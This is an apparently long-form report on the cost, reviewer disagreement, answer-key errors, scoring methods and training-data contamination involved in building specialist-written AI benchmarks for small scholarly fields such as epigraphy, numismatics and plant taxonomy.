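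Physics was one of the five fields, yet about two-thirds of the physics questions that failed the first check stayed uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues, most of them in a university physics department, reached a verdict on the questions they read. The two sets differ, since Yeadon and colleagues had chosen text-only problems that required several steps of reasoning. Still, the contrast suggests that whether a question was marked "uncertain" often depended more on the reviewers' resources than on the question itself.

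Zhai and colleagues kept the uncertain questions and labelled each one with the reason for the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it. These labels are more useful than an error rate alone, because a Semitic epigrapher could find the relevant questions without reading all 2,500. But until such specialists volunteer, anyone who wants a reliable exam has to leave the uncertain questions out. A test made only from the 1,811 confirmed and repaired questions would include no humanities question that had needed a repair, and would lean even further towards mathematics and science.

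The organisers could have avoided some of this by asking every contributor for evidence that a second reviewer could check without being one of the few people who already knew the answer. For the tombstone, that would be its number in *The Roman Inscriptions of Britain*. For the hummingbird bone, it could be a published description or a photograph of a dissection. The reviewer would still need some training to use the evidence. Curated databases often include such references because their editors expect other specialists to check the entries.

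### HLE-Diamond and the scores of late 2026

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. In October 2026, the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. The margin of error for a score on 1,000 questions is about three percentage points.

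On the original exam, the best model in the *Nature* paper's main group scored below 10% in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model had tools for that test, so the figure is not a closed-book result and can't be compared directly with the 68% on HLE-Diamond. It does show that a leading AI system can now answer most of the questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of 2024. Neither score measures how well a model knows Palmyrene inscriptions or hummingbird anatomy, because the exam has too few questions on any such subject.

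## How many specialists there are and what their time costs

Humanity's Last Exam spread its questions over more than a hundred subjects, so it needed little time from specialists in any one small field. A test with 300 questions about inscriptions alone would need much more time from the specialists in that field. Whether they could provide it depends on how many of them there are and what would persuade them to help.

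### Counting the specialists

The best count of plant taxonomists comes from the names they publish. A botanist at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh used the 1.6 million names in the December 2024 release of the World Flora Online Plant List to count the people who published new plant names in each decade. The number has risen steadily since the eighteenth century, apart from dips around the world wars, and the counts suggest that about ten thousand plant taxonomists are working today. They exclude botanists who identify plants or write regional surveys without naming anything, but include people who named one species as students and then left the field. Careers may also be getting shorter, but the data contain too many errors to be sure.

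Europe's insect taxonomists are declining in number and their average age is rising, according to a study described in *Who will save us?* from CETAF, a network of European natural history institutions. The study combined publication records with a survey answered by more than 1,500 insect taxonomists, and found that 41.4% of insect orders had too few specialists. The number of taxonomists could still be growing elsewhere. Costello, Wilson and Houlding (2013) noted that more people were describing species than in earlier decades, though each described fewer. The Edinburgh botanist thinks much of this work has moved from Europe and North America to countries with more species.

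A field can have many specialists but few who can check a particular fact. *The Silent Extinction of Species and Taxonomists* cites a specialist's estimate that 42.7% of the 35,650 animal species recorded in Hungary have no expert in the country, and another 33.7% have only one or two experts, many of them retired. If each question needs one writer and two independent checkers, Hungary could cover less than a quarter of these species without help from abroad.

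Congress attendance is the best available measure of how many epigraphers there are. AIEGL (2013), the international association for Greek and Latin epigraphy, reported more than 550 registered participants at its 2012 congress in Berlin. Only 167 of them were members, so a membership list would miss most of the people active in the field. The attendance figure probably includes students and historians who only sometimes work with inscriptions, and it leaves out epigraphers who didn't attend. For the 2022 congress in Bordeaux, CIEGL 2022's *Troisième circulaire* (2021) reported 240 proposed papers and room for 160. AIEGL's *Nouvelles de l’A.I.E.G.L. 2024* (2024) lists 32 new members in 2023 and 53 in 2024, but new members alone can't show whether the field is growing.

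CoinsWeekly's *Euphoria at the International Numismatic Congress* reports that the 2022 congress in Warsaw drew 800 participants from 46 countries, even though the Polish government had barred Russian scholars. This was the highest attendance in the event's history, according to the *Proceedings of the XVI International Numismatic Congress*. Participants included coin dealers and collectors, some of whom know coins as well as any academic. CoinsWeekly also reports that, despite the high turnout, universities and heritage bodies have been cutting the posts that many of the researchers there depend on.

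Collège de France's *XXXth International Papyrology Congress* reports nearly four hundred researchers at the congress. A test maker can reasonably assume that several hundred people are active in each of these small fields, and that perhaps a few dozen of them know a given region or period well enough to check a disputed answer.

### GPQA and its experts

GPQA, published in 2023, was an influential early test written by paid specialists. Its graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry are meant to be hard to answer even with a web search. One of its creators, writing on an NYU website, put the cost at about $120,000, not counting his own salary, and the average pay at almost $100 an hour.

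The time for each question was roughly as follows:

| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the question | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Answer it as an expert in the same field | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Answer it as a non-expert | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The writer could revise the question after the first expert's comments. The non-experts often worked for longer than 20 minutes, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. They were there to show that the question was hard for people outside the field, and this check took up half of the two hours. A test drawn at random from a catalogue doesn't need the check, because its questions don't have to be hard.

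The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, they acknowledged that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, so the experts disagreed with the writer about 26% of the time before the creators removed any questions. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used version, includes a question only if both experts answered correctly, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake.

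Most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so GPQA's creator thinks a test maker has to rely partly on their interest in the project. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models.

### Hourly rates in 2025 and 2026

Academic projects have mostly paid far less than GPQA did. *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through specialist documents and images, paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour, which it compares to a teaching assistant's pay at their universities. *M2-Verify* (2026) recruited 92 people with graduate degrees through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid them an average of $14. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $30 an hour, and *SATA-BENCH* (2025) paid reviewers at least $35.

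These rates paid for different levels of expertise. M2-Verify matched people to questions by broad field, so someone with a nursing degree could review a claim from any branch of medicine. *DeepFact* (2026), which paid about $30 an hour, asked doctoral students to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own research. In trials, more senior researchers had often been less attentive to fine details. The work took more than 400 hours, which comes to about $12,000 at the average rate.

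AI companies offer more. Many of them hire specialists through Mercor, a San Francisco firm. Its job advertisement *History Expert (PhD)* offers $30 to $60 an hour for writing historical problems and assessing a model's answers. Another, *Social Sciences PhD Expert*, offers historians $60 to $70. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article, reports rates from $10 for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor put the average at $86.

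A budget of $100 an hour is generous for someone with a history doctorate, but it may not be enough for a professor who is the only person able to check a particular group of inscriptions.

### A budget for 300 questions

The cost of writing and checking a test is

cost = *n* × (*w* + *k* × *c*) × *r*

where *n* is the number of questions, *w* the hours needed to write one, *k* the number of checks, *c* the hours per check and *r* the hourly rate. Suppose each of 300 questions takes 1.5 hours to write and has two half-hour checks. The total is 300 × (1.5 + 2 × 0.5), or 750 hours, which costs $75,000 at $100 an hour. If 25 specialists share the work equally, each writes 12 questions and checks 24, which takes 30 hours.

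The table changes one part of this plan at a time.

| Plan | Total hours | Cost | Hours per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 750 | $75,000 | 30 |
| Pay of $60 an hour | 750 | $45,000 | 30 |
| Checks of 15 minutes, as in GPQA | 600 | $60,000 | 24 |
| Checks of two hours | 1,650 | $165,000 | 66 |
| 26% of questions rejected and replaced | 1,013 | $101,000 | 41 |
| Four times as many questions, to halve the margin of error | 3,000 | $300,000 | 120 |
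| Only five qualified specialists | 750 | $75,000 | 150 |
| Questions generated from a database | 100 | $10,000 | 4 |

The last row assumes that specialists spend 40 hours designing question templates and choosing suitable database fields. A program then writes the questions, and two specialists check a random sample of 60 for half an hour each. The figure leaves out the programmer's time and the many years of work that went into the database.

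Writing takes 450 of the 750 hours in the original plan. Checking would take longer than writing if each check lasted more than 45 minutes, which is likely for questions with no published answer. Even careful checking can miss many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a later update addressed errors in 42% of them. If the same share of the 300 questions each needed an hour of repair and two new half-hour checks, the cost would rise by another $25,200.

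The budget also excludes marking. If a specialist spent five minutes on each reply, marking one model would take 25 hours, and marking twenty models would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. Test makers pay for writing the questions once, but they would have to pay for marking again whenever new models came out. A program can do most of the marking if it has detailed instructions, but writing those takes time too. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent more than ten hours on the instructions for one task, summarising legal cases. Questions with short answers, such as a mint or a year, avoid most of this work.

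### Pay, prizes and other incentives

Hourly pay is the simplest arrangement, and it probably appeals most to doctoral students and to people who have trained in a field but can't find a job in it. However, it rewards time spent rather than accuracy. To address this, DeepFact hid some questions with known answers among the others and paid only the reviewers who passed that check.

Prizes did little for accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam, but test makers can use them in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered prize money to measure how well people do on the test. It guaranteed each participant $150 for four and a half hours and divided another $10,000 among the top performers. A test maker in a small field could pay everyone a basic fee, plus a reward for each error they find in the answer key.

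Offering specialists co-authorship costs nothing. Humanity's Last Exam did this, and EXPERTLONGBENCH has legal and scientific specialists among its co-authors. But co-authors have a stake in the test's reputation, so they are not the best people to audit it. Publishing their names also shows everyone in a small field who might have written or checked a disputed question.

A grant to a learned society would let people who know the field choose the reviewers. It would also be a lot of money for such a society. The American Society of Greek and Latin Epigraphy charges full members $45 a year (ASGLE 2025), so a $75,000 grant would equal the annual dues of nearly 1,700 people. A society that came to rely on such grants might hesitate to criticise the company that paid them, so it should have a written right to publish the results, whatever they are.

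The most attractive option is to pay specialists for checking that they already want done. Numismatists could correct the translations that GPT-4o drafted for RPC, or epigraphers could examine the stones for which EDH and EDCS record different surviving letters. This work would improve the database, and a dated copy of the corrected entries could serve as the answer key. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems explains that the institute chooses them because mathematicians want the solutions, not because they are difficult for AI. But if specialists choose which entries to check first, the corrected ones won't be a random sample. The test maker could fix this by drawing a random sample first and paying specialists to check those entries.

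### Is this a good use of scarce time?

One objection is that specialists should spend their time on research. The 750 hours in the original plan are about five months of full-time work. In that time, an epigrapher could encode 750 to 1,500 inscriptions by hand, at half an hour to an hour each. Specialists would write the questions once, and AI companies could use the results for years to improve their products.

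The objection is strong when specialists write questions that have no use outside the test, but much weaker when they correct a database, because their colleagues can use the corrections even if nobody runs the test. Specialists also need to know how reliable the models are. Epigraphers already use models to restore and encode texts, and their 2027 congress at the University of Bologna will have a session on AI. An independent error rate would help them decide which of these uses to trust. It would be fair for companies to pay for this work, but not to control the result.

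According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems, has the solutions to all but 50 of those, and must give written permission before Epoch AI can share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know this. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI accepted that they "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

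A company that holds the answers can't easily show that its score is fair, and its competitors start at a disadvantage, though OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained on the problems. Contributors who felt misled would also be hard to replace in a small field. Before contributors begin, test makers should tell them who is paying, who will own the questions and who will see the answers.

### When everyone knows everyone

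In a small field, removing names from a question may not hide who wrote it. If only three people work on one city's coinage, the other two can probably guess. A junior scholar may then hesitate to reject a professor's answer, especially if that professor might later review their job application.

Epigraphers have had public quarrels of this kind. LatinNow's *The epigraphy congress* (2022), written by a member of a research project on Roman-era writing, describes professors at the Bordeaux congress "ganging up" on a project led by a postdoctoral researcher, mainly over digital methods. Some junior scholars were also in tears after outbursts about which languages people should use. This is one person's account, and the writer enjoyed most of the congress, but it suggests that a reviewer's fear of being identified is reasonable. A coordinator from outside the field could collect the verdicts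 and publish only the agreed answer and its evidence.

Two reviewers may not be independent even if they are anonymous. They may have had the same supervisor or rely on the same catalogue, in which case their agreement adds little to a single opinion. One of them may even have written the database entry. Asking reviewers for their evidence as well as their verdict would reveal some of this overlap.

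Repeated testing uses up specialists as well as questions. Anyone who has written or checked part of a test can't later take it to show how well a specialist does. Suppose a field has 100 qualified people, and each year's version needs 25 who haven't seen an earlier one. The field would run out after four years, even if everyone agreed to take part and nobody was set aside to take the test. Allowing people to return would solve this, but a specialist who writes questions every year will tend to keep returning to the same topics.

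The most serious conflict arises when specialists also write training data. In its social sciences advertisement, Mercor asks historians to write ideal answers to train a model and to devise tasks that expose the weaknesses of current ones. Suppose a numismatist who favours Kraay's date for the first Athenian owls writes training answers for one company, then helps to write the answer key for an independent test. That company's model may score well because it has learned this numismatist's opinions, while a rival that gives another scholar's date loses marks. One person's views could decide the result on many questions in a field with thirty specialists, but would have little effect on the total score in a field with thousands.

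Test makers can ask contributors to declare such work, but the declarations may be incomplete. Neither Mercor advertisement names the AI company, so an applicant may not know whose model the work will train. Excluding everyone who has done this work might leave too few reviewers. A more practical rule is to bar these specialists from questions on topics they have written training data about, and to report scores separately for questions written and checked only by specialists without a conflict of interest.

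## Scoring when specialists disagree

Specialists with no conflict of interest still disagree, and a test maker has to decide how to mark a model's answer when they do. Knowing how often specialists in the field give different answers to the same question helps with that decision. Biologists have measured this for some plants and plankton, but apparently epigraphers haven't for inscriptions, nor have numismatists for coins.

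### Misnamed plants

A herbarium is a collection of dried plants whose labels record the names botanists have given them. In *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (2015), Goodwin, Harris and colleagues traced the naming history of *Aframomum*, a genus of African gingers. Harris and another botanist had just revised the whole genus using about 4,500 specimens from 40 herbaria. The team treated the names in that revision as correct and compared all earlier names with them.

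A plant collected in 1938 was first identified only as a member of the ginger family. In 1945 a botanist named it *Aframomum alboviolaceum*. In 1976 another botanist decided that it fitted no known species, and in 2014 the revision placed it in a new species, *Aframomum lutarium*. An answer key copied from the label between 1945 and 1976 would have given the wrong species.

The study's main result is that at least 58% of the specimens had the wrong name before the revision. The supplement by Goodwin and colleagues shows what the 58% includes.

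| Decade | Correct name | Synonym of the correct name | Genus or family only | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–09 | 12% | 11% | 4% | 73% |
| 1950–59 | 12% | 14% | 31% | 44% |
| 2000–09 | 42% | 8% | 32% | 18% |

In 2000–09, only 18% of the specimens were labelled as a different species. Labels that gave only a genus or family were incomplete rather than false, much like a model's abstentions. "Correct" also means only that a name matches the opinion of the two botanists who revised the genus.

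The team also compared names between herbaria, which didn't depend on that revision. Collectors often send pieces of the same plant to several herbaria, which should all give it the same name. Among 9,222 such collections of dipterocarps, a family of tropical trees, 29.1% had different names in different herbaria. Some of the differing names may be old and new names for the same species, but herbaria that agree may all have the same wrong name.

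Goodwin and colleagues conclude that more than half of all tropical plant specimens are probably misnamed, a large extrapolation from a few groups. A botanist writing for the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh would have guessed about 20% before the study and now accepts that the share is well over half, though not in every group.

Because of these errors, questions about where a species grows need more checking than questions about the history of its name. A misnamed specimen doesn't change who first published a name, but databases use specimens to record where species live, so a misnamed ginger could add a country where the species has never grown.

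### Naming the same shells

Labels written decades apart partly reflect changes in knowledge. *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera* (Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) tested how much specialists disagree at one time by having 21 researchers name the same specimens. Planktonic foraminifera are single-celled sea creatures with shells, usually well under a millimetre across. The researchers received two sets of 300 shells, either glued to slides or as photographs. They had a list of species and a handbook to follow, and couldn't consult each other.

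| Shells | Everyone agreed | More than half agreed | Average match with the most common name, slides | Average match, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 150 micrometres | 15% | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Over 125 micrometres | 8% | 70% | 68% | 61% |

Nearly everyone recognised *Orbulina universa*, which is a sphere, but participants disagreed widely about *Neogloboquadrina pachyderma*. Length of experience, which ranged from three months to 39 years among those who used the slides, made no clear difference. For some shells, only 19% of participants chose the most common name. Nobody can find out who was right, because empty shells contain no DNA to test. Participants also could not turn the shells over, which probably made the task harder than ordinary work.

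Fenton, Baranowski and colleagues (2018), in *Factors affecting consistency and accuracy in identifying modern macroperforate planktonic foraminifera*, let people turn the shells. Their 23 participants were the four teachers of a short course in London and 19 less experienced people, mostly its students. The teachers also provided the answer key for the 100 shells. When they disagreed, they used a stronger microscope, brought in an outside expert and discussed the shell until they reached a decision.

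Even so, the teachers' original answers matched the key only 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. When the teachers said they were confident, they were right 93% of the time. A test maker should therefore ask reviewers for both their answer and how sure they are of it.

The same specialist can also give different answers on different days. In *An empirical assessment of the consistency of taxonomic identifications*, analysts at six marine laboratories counted the same plankton samples on two separate days. More than 83% of the variation in their counts came from inconsistency within individual analysts. Culverhouse argues that anyone who relies on expert identifications should account for the limits of human sight and thinking. Specialists' answers can change when they are tired or when they expect a sample to contain certain things.

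Results for dinoflagellates, another group of plankton, are similar. Trained people typically match their own earlier labels 67–83% of the time, but reach only 43% consensus. Those who routinely make a particular distinction do much better and are 84–95% accurate. A test maker should look for people who work on the exact group being tested, not just in the right field.

### No comparable figures for coins or inscriptions

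Nobody appears to have published an agreement rate for numismatists or epigraphers who independently dated or attributed the same objects. The closest evidence for inscriptions is the blind comparison of restorations by McGovern's team, which measured whether specialists found a reading plausible, not whether they would have proposed the same one.

Disagreement among specialists is well documented. *Problems in the Paleographic Dating of Inscriptions* discusses attempts to redate the Siloam Tunnel inscription from Jerusalem and other well-known texts, and the weaknesses of dating a text by the shapes of its letters. This method can be circular, because the dates of letter shapes may come from stones that scholars dated by their letter shapes. Papyrologists can more easily measure such errors, because some Greek papyri have secure dates to compare with an expert's estimate.

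*Supporting the analysis of a large coin hoard with AI*, by Deligio, Tolle and Wigg-Wolf, describes reviewing and improving experts' classifications of Celtic coins, partly to understand how the experts judged coins in poor condition. This review is useful, but it doesn't show how often independent experts would agree. Disagreement over a coin's condition may be greater. In *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions*, Bowers (2016) reports never having met anyone who could consistently apply the eleven official grades for coins in mint state. Owners resubmit the same coin to the same grading company and get a higher grade. This is one experienced observer's opinion, not a measurement.

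The figures for shells can't be used to estimate how often numismatists disagree. Two numismatists will almost always agree about a mint whose name is legible on the coin, but they may well disagree about one they have to infer from style. Anyone building a test on coins would have to measure disagreement separately for each kind of question.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, because two people who both favour that answer will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

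κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two numismatists each assign 100 worn coins to the mint of Rome or the mint of Lyon.

| | Second numismatist: Rome | Second numismatist: Lyon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First numismatist: Rome | 75 | 10 | 85 |
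| First numismatist: Lyon | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two numismatists agree on 80 of the 100 coins, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each chooses Rome for 85% of the coins. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose Rome for 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of the coins and both choose Lyon for 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Adding these gives a *p*ₑ of 0.745, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. Kappa is low because the numismatists agree mostly as a result of both usually choosing Rome.

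If they had agreed on 40 coins from each mint and disagreed on 20, their agreement would still be 80%, but *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Test makers should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa.

Fenton and colleagues calculated kappa between the names participants gave the shells and the answer key. It was 0.58 overall, 0.78 for the teachers and 0.54 for the others. These values are close to the accuracy figures because the shells belonged to 26 species, so few names would match the key by chance. Kappa differed much more between confident identifications (0.76) and unconfident ones (0.21) than between teachers and others.

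In its basic form, kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so a ten-year gap between two dates counts the same as a gap of three centuries. It also cannot detect a mistake that all the raters make.

### When reviewers learned from the same teacher

Shared mistakes are a particular danger in small fields, where reviewers may have had the same teacher or learned from the same handbook. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent and they never choose the same wrong answer, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and every answer they agree on is right.

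Now suppose a handbook has misled both reviewers on the same 5% of questions, and their other mistakes are independent. Each is still wrong on 10%, but they now agree on about 90%, and about one in eighteen of the agreed answers is wrong. They appear more reliable, although neither knows more, and further checks by people who use the same handbook wouldn't reveal the errors.

The foraminifera studies provide some evidence that shared training has this effect. Al-Sabouni and colleagues grouped participants into "schools" by who had taught them and who had taught their teachers. People from the same school generally gave more similar answers, while self-taught people were more likely to differ from the majority. Al-Sabouni and colleagues call this result only indicative for the photographs, because just two schools had more than one member in that test. They add that the four teachers in Fenton's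 study all came from one school, which may help explain their relatively high score.

A good teacher can reduce careless mistakes among reviewers with similar training, but agreement between reviewers from different schools is stronger evidence that an answer is correct. A test maker can ask reviewers who trained them and which handbooks they use, then give each question to people with different backgrounds. This may be impossible in a field with only five qualified people, in which case the test maker should at least report how the reviewers are connected.

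### How wrong keys change a model's score

Suppose a share *e* of a test's questions have a wrong answer in the key. On the sound questions, which make up 1 − *e* of the test, a model is right with probability *a*. On the others, it gets a mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which happens with probability *m*. Adding the two parts gives

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

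In a hypothetical test, 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, close to the 15.4% disagreement rate in Humanity's Last Exam. Error and disagreement rates can differ because reviewers can reject a correct answer or miss a wrong one. Model A usually gives the right answer. Model B is right slightly less often, but has learned the mistakes in the database that supplied the key.

| | Model A | Model B |
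|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound questions (*a*) | 90% | 85% |
| Chance of matching a wrong key (*m*) | 5% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 77% | 86% |
| Real accuracy | 90% | At most 74% |

Model A's measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 77%. Model B's is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 86%. Model B therefore scores nine points higher, although model A is better on the questions where the key is right. The last row assumes that A also gives the true answer to 90% of the questions where the key is wrong. B can give the true answer to at most 10% of them, because it repeats the database's mistake on the other 90%.

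A small share of wrong keys can reverse the ranking. With these values of *a* and *m*, model B overtakes model A when *e* exceeds about 5.6%.

A model that gave the true answer to every question on this test would score only 1 − *e*, or 85%, under the formula. A model that scores 95% must be repeating some of the key's errors, unless reviewers have overestimated how many there are.

#### Random errors and repeated errors

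The reversal occurs only when the two models have very different values of *m*. If both matched a wrong key 5% of the time, model A would score 77% and model B 73%, which is the right order. Random slips in a key usually leave the order right, because a model is unlikely to make the same ones.

*Understanding Ancient Coin Images* (2019) describes software trained to recognise objects on the reverses of coins, using keywords from the coins' descriptions as labels. Some labels were wrong because a word such as "shield" referred to the obverse. The researchers expected these errors to be unsystematic and to have little effect among many correct labels, and report that their results confirmed this. Correct examples can outweigh bad ones in training, but every wrong label in an answer key can still lower a model's score.

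A model can learn a convention that editors have applied thousands of times. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) describes models that date Greek papyri from their text. The training dates come from editors, who by convention place a document within a single century when its text has no dating formula or similar clue. As the paper notes, a model trained on these dates learns to reproduce the editors' judgement, including the century boundaries. It would score well against the same editors' dates even where those dates were wrong.

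A test maker can estimate *m* by asking specialists to find wrong keys and then counting how often a model gives the same wrong answers. This takes a large sample. If 15% of the keys on a 300-question test are wrong, specialists can find 45 wrong keys, enough to estimate an *m* of 90% to within about nine points. If they checked only 60 questions, they would find about nine wrong keys, too few for a useful estimate.

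Without an estimate of *m*, the model's real accuracy is very uncertain. For example, if 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 77% could have been right on anywhere from 73% to 91% of the sound questions.

### What each remedy loses

Dropping disputed questions is the easiest way to handle them, but it may overstate a model's accuracy. If Al-Sabouni's team had dropped every shell without a majority name, they would have lost 21% of the shells in the set over 150 micrometres and 30% in the set over 125 micrometres, mostly from species that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a quarter of a field's questions are disputed, and a model gives a defensible answer to 90% of the undisputed questions but only 50% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy for the whole field is 80%, but its score on the reduced test would be 90%. Anyone who drops questions should publish how many they dropped and why.

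Accepting several answers, such as both dates for the first Athenian owls, keeps disputed questions in the test but makes guessing easier. If two of the four options in a multiple-choice question are acceptable, a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter. A model also gets full marks for stating one view as if nobody disputed it. The test maker needs to decide in advance which answers qualify. One possibility is to accept any answer that a specialist has defended in print and that later evidence hasn't ruled out.

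Scoring answers by a broader category, such as genus instead of species, is sometimes enough to resolve a disagreement. But Al-Sabouni and colleagues found that specialists often confused shells from different genera, so grouping related species would have removed only some of the disagreement.

*Accepting a range* suits dates and counts. In a test for phytoplankton analysts reported by NMBAQC (2015), a quality-control scheme for marine laboratories, some questions accepted answers within one cell of the reference answer. Dates are harder because a model can also give a range, and "sometime in antiquity" would include almost any correct date. One solution is to divide the number of years shared by the model's range and the answer key's range by the total number of years they cover together. If the key is 525–500 BC and the model says 550–500 BC, they share 25 of 50 years, so the score is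 0.5. If the model says 600–400 BC, the score falls to 0.125.

But this method is unfair to precise answers. An answer of 515–510 BC would score only 0.2, even though it falls entirely within the key's range. Test makers could give full marks to any answer inside that range and use the overlap score only for answers that extend beyond it. They should also be lenient where the ends of a range are conventional. If an editor dated a papyrus to the second century only from its general character, an answer of AD 205 isn't clearly wrong.

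*Naming the authority* turns a disputed question into one with a definite answer, as with the Red List category of an elephant species that biologists have split. It also helps with inscriptions, because digital projects have adopted competing terminologies, as Heřmánková and colleagues note. But in both cases the question then also tests knowledge of one particular database. Naming an authority works only if the authority gives the answer directly. Al-Sabouni's participants all had the same handbook and still disagreed, because they had to apply its descriptions to real shells.

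#### Scoring against the spread of opinion

A test maker can record how many specialists support each answer instead of choosing one. In the phytoplankton test, NMBAQC reports that analysts split 70:30 in favour of counting a cell that was only half visible at the edge of an image. The table compares two ways to score a model that gives a probability for each answer.

| Model's reply | Credit for matching specialists (higher is better) | Squared distance (lower is better) |
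|---|---|---|
| 100% count it | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 70% count it, 30% don't | 0.58 | 0 |
| 50% each | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100% don't count it | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The middle column multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the share of specialists who chose it, then adds the results. A model scores highest on this measure by putting all its probability on the most popular answer. The last column subtracts the specialists' share from the model's probability for each answer, squares the differences and adds them. This score is lowest, and therefore best, when the model's probabilities match the specialists' shares.

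Scoring against the spread of specialists' answers is the most informative method for real disputes, such as those over Seshat's coded inferences, but it needs many specialists. With only ten, a 70% share of the answers has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. If all ten spent half an hour on each of 300 questions, the work would take 1,500 hours and cost $150,000 at $100 an hour. The spread also includes careless mistakes. If specialists often change their own answers from one day to the next, a 70:30 split may not reflect two schools of thought. Asking each specialist some of the questions twice would show how much of the spread comes from inconsistency.

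The same data can provide a human baseline. The test maker can score each specialist against the others, using the same method as for the models. If specialists average 77%, a model that scores 75% is close to their level of agreement with each other, although 75% might look poor on its own.

#### Letting the author reply

Some disagreements disappear when people compare evidence, but most of these methods treat them as fixed. Al-Sabouni and colleagues think their participants would probably have rejected some of the majority names if they had been able to explain their choices. Fenton's team allowed discussion and reached a decision on every shell.

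For a written test, several reviewers should answer each question before seeing the answer key. The question's author can then reply to any objections with evidence, and someone who hasn't yet taken part can decide. Humanity's Last Exam showed why this is useful, because a single reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that the others had missed. But reviewers may defer to a senior author, so anonymous written arguments are safer. The person who decides should also be able to mark a question as unresolved.

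If reviewers object to 45 of the 300 questions, and the author and three others spend half an hour on each, the discussion takes 90 hours of their combined time and costs $9,000. Some objections will reveal errors, which the test maker can correct. Others will arise because specialists follow different conventions, and the test maker can settle these by naming an authority in the question. Only the unresolved questions then need a larger panel. Even if all 45 remained unresolved, ten specialists would need a combined 225 hours to assess them, compared with 1,500 for the whole test.

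## How answers leak into training data and into the test

According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), earlier access to an answer spoils a score only if it lets the model succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. In a test of what models know about ancient coins, a model that can name the city that struck a bronze coin because it trained on a copy of RPC therefore deserves the mark, just as a numismatist does who learned the fact from the same catalogue.

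A model can score too high if it has learned the test's own questions. Suppose a model knows 30% of RPC's 70,000 types and is tested on 300 of them, drawn at random. It should score about 30%. If its training data included those 300 questions and their answers, it might score 100% while still knowing only 30% of the other types, so the sample would no longer represent the catalogue. Training on the whole catalogue doesn't cause this problem, because the model had the same chance to learn every type.

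When a test is meant to measure inference, prior knowledge of the text is also leakage. A model that has memorised a decree can fill a gap in it without comparing it to similar texts. The Ithaca and Bologna studies therefore tested models on texts that were not in the training data.

### Published test files and copied databases

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that models learn test files. The researchers examined four base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the correct answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. The table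 shows the results for three of the models.

| Test | Subject | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 85.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

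When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have answered some of those questions without the leak. These tests are all popular and widely copied, so a little-known file of coin questions might leak less.

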